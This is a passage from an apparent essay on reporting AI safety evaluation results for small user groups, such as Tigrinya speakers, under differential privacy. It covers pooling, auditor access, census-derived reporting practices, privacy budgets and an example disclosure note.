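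V is the variance of the true rates across groups, and S is the group's sampling variance. Suppose the average rate is 3% and true rates typically differ from it by 3 percentage points, so V is 9. For 20 Tigrinya speakers with an observed rate of 20%, the sampling error is about 9 points, so S is about 80. The group's own result then gets a weight of 10%, and its pooled rate is 4.7%. Noise at ε = 1 would reduce the weight to about 7%.

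If the four failures were bad luck, 4.7% is a much better estimate than 20%. But if the assistant really fails one Tigrinya speaker in five, perhaps because it mistranslates the names of medicines, pooling hides the group that most needs help. Bi and colleagues warn that choosing the amount of pooling to maximise average accuracy can hide errors for a small subgroup. A safety evaluator should publish the unpooled result beside the pooled one, and retest any group where the two differ widely.

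Pooling reduces each person's influence on the result, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* shows how a publisher can get a guarantee by releasing one random draw from the model's range of plausible values instead of its best estimate. The draw equals the best estimate plus Gaussian noise of a known size. In the paper's data on smoking in 52 areas of Washington state, changing one person's answer moved the typical area's pooled estimate less than half as far as its unpooled estimate, so the same noise gave more protection. Publishing all the areas together used at most a few per cent more of the privacy budget than publishing only the most exposed area.

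However, the guarantee assumes that the variances in the model are public, although the publisher has to estimate them from the same confidential data. It would also no longer hold if the publisher released the best estimates too. It is safer to publish noisy counts and then pool those. The pooling uses no more of the privacy budget, and readers can use the published counts to try a different model.

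### Showing the exact table to an auditor

In a secure setting, a vetted auditor could read the four conversations in which Tigrinya speakers received dangerous advice, which no public table can show. The auditor could confirm that the advice was dangerous, look for a common cause, and perhaps report that the assistant confuses two medicines in Tigrinya. That finding would help Tigrinya speakers more than a precise failure rate and wouldn't identify anyone.

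Barocas and colleagues say that outside evaluators may be more credible than a developer's own team, but can usually only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. The developer knows how the system's parts fit together and has more resources. Giving an outside auditor access to the developer's records would combine some advantages of both.

Statistical agencies already run research centres of this kind, where staff check results before researchers can take them out. According to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, staff should consider everything the agency has already released, but in practice they rely on simple rules, such as a minimum number of records behind each result. These rules can't limit the total risk. If the earlier releases and the auditor's figures all used differential privacy, staff could add up the privacy losses.

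Restricted access requires everyone else to take the auditor's word. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may get a lenient one, and a group representing Tigrinya speakers may never qualify for access. Restricted access therefore works better as a supplement to a public table than as a replacement for it. Even a coarse or noisy table gives outsiders some basis for questioning an auditor's report that nothing is wrong.

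### Reporting practices from the census

The 2020 census suggests four practices for evaluators who decide to use noise.

**Publish the unadjusted noisy values, with intervals.** Readers can then combine groups without the upward bias that comes from replacing negative counts with zero.

A reader who sees a negative count, such as −1 self-harm failures, may conclude that the whole table is nonsense. The Bureau withheld negative counts in File A "to avoid misinterpretation", but withholding them also biases the remaining counts upwards. A developer can avoid both problems by giving most readers a range and putting the raw values in a separate file. For −1 with a margin of 3, the range would be "0 to 2".

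The redistricting lawyers' worry about a second set of official figures matters much less here, because people don't use safety tables to draw voting districts. The range for a failure rate should also include sampling error. File A's margins leave it out because a census has none, and safety evaluators who did the same would make their results look far too certain. A range that covers both privacy noise and sampling error still doesn't account for biased recruitment.

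**Publishers could set accuracy targets for small groups first.** For the redistricting data, the Bureau's main accuracy target was for the largest racial or ethnic group in each area. For File A, it set a margin of error for each type of group and area, then calculated the privacy budget needed to meet it. File A was more useful to small groups because they knew in advance how accurate their figures would be.

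However, this can require a large privacy budget. If each person belongs to only one group, a margin of ±m requires ρ = 1.92/m², so halving the margin quadruples the budget. Ten overlapping tables, each with a margin of ±3, would need a total ρ of 2.1, or an ε of about 12 at δ = 0.00001, which is a weak privacy guarantee. An evaluator should therefore also set a maximum budget and publish fewer tables if it can't meet both limits. A margin of ±1 also makes little sense for a group of 20, where sampling error is much larger.

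**Publishers could test the design on old data with the people who will use it.** In 2019 the Bureau tried its main program on the 1940 census, according to the National Academies. The individual records from that census are now public, so outsiders could compare the noisy results with the true ones. A test on 2010 data later that year revealed the large errors on tribal lands. In *Product Will Provide Detailed Racial and Ethnic Groups* (2023), the U.S. Census Bureau invited comments on example data for File A eight months before its release.

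Tests take time and don't guarantee improvement. According to the National Academies, when health statisticians repeated their analysis on a later demonstration file, they found only "minimal improvements". AI systems change every few months, so a developer could replace a system before a long consultation ends. But a developer could test the format of its tables once and reuse it for many systems.

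A more serious difficulty is that a developer would expose its users if it published exact old results about them to compare with noisy ones. The Bureau could make this comparison because it had already published its 2010 tables. A developer could instead compare exact and noisy results from invented prompts, which need no protection. It could also ask groups representing deafblind people or Tigrinya speakers which noisy tables they could use.

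Readers need to be told both the privacy budget and the protected unit, because a budget means little alone. In File A, the eleven combinations of area and group type have a total ρ of about 4.9 if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, but about 9.9 if they differ by altering one person's record. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these totals convert to ε values of about 26 and 40 for the same tables.

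Critics will object that hardly anyone understands ε, and that publishing it invites arguments about whether the number is too high. The second complaint is really a reason to publish it, since outsiders can't otherwise question the developer's choice. The developer can deal with the first by explaining the guarantee in plain words. A note below the invented table could read:

> We tested one conversation per user and added random noise to protect each user's result (ε = 1 for the whole table). With the noise, the table shows 5 cases of dangerous medical advice among 20 Tigrinya speakers. The real number in this test is probably between 2 and 8. The rate of dangerous advice for all Tigrinya speakers is probably between 5% and 53%. If someone already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular user had received dangerous advice, this table could raise that to at most 73%.
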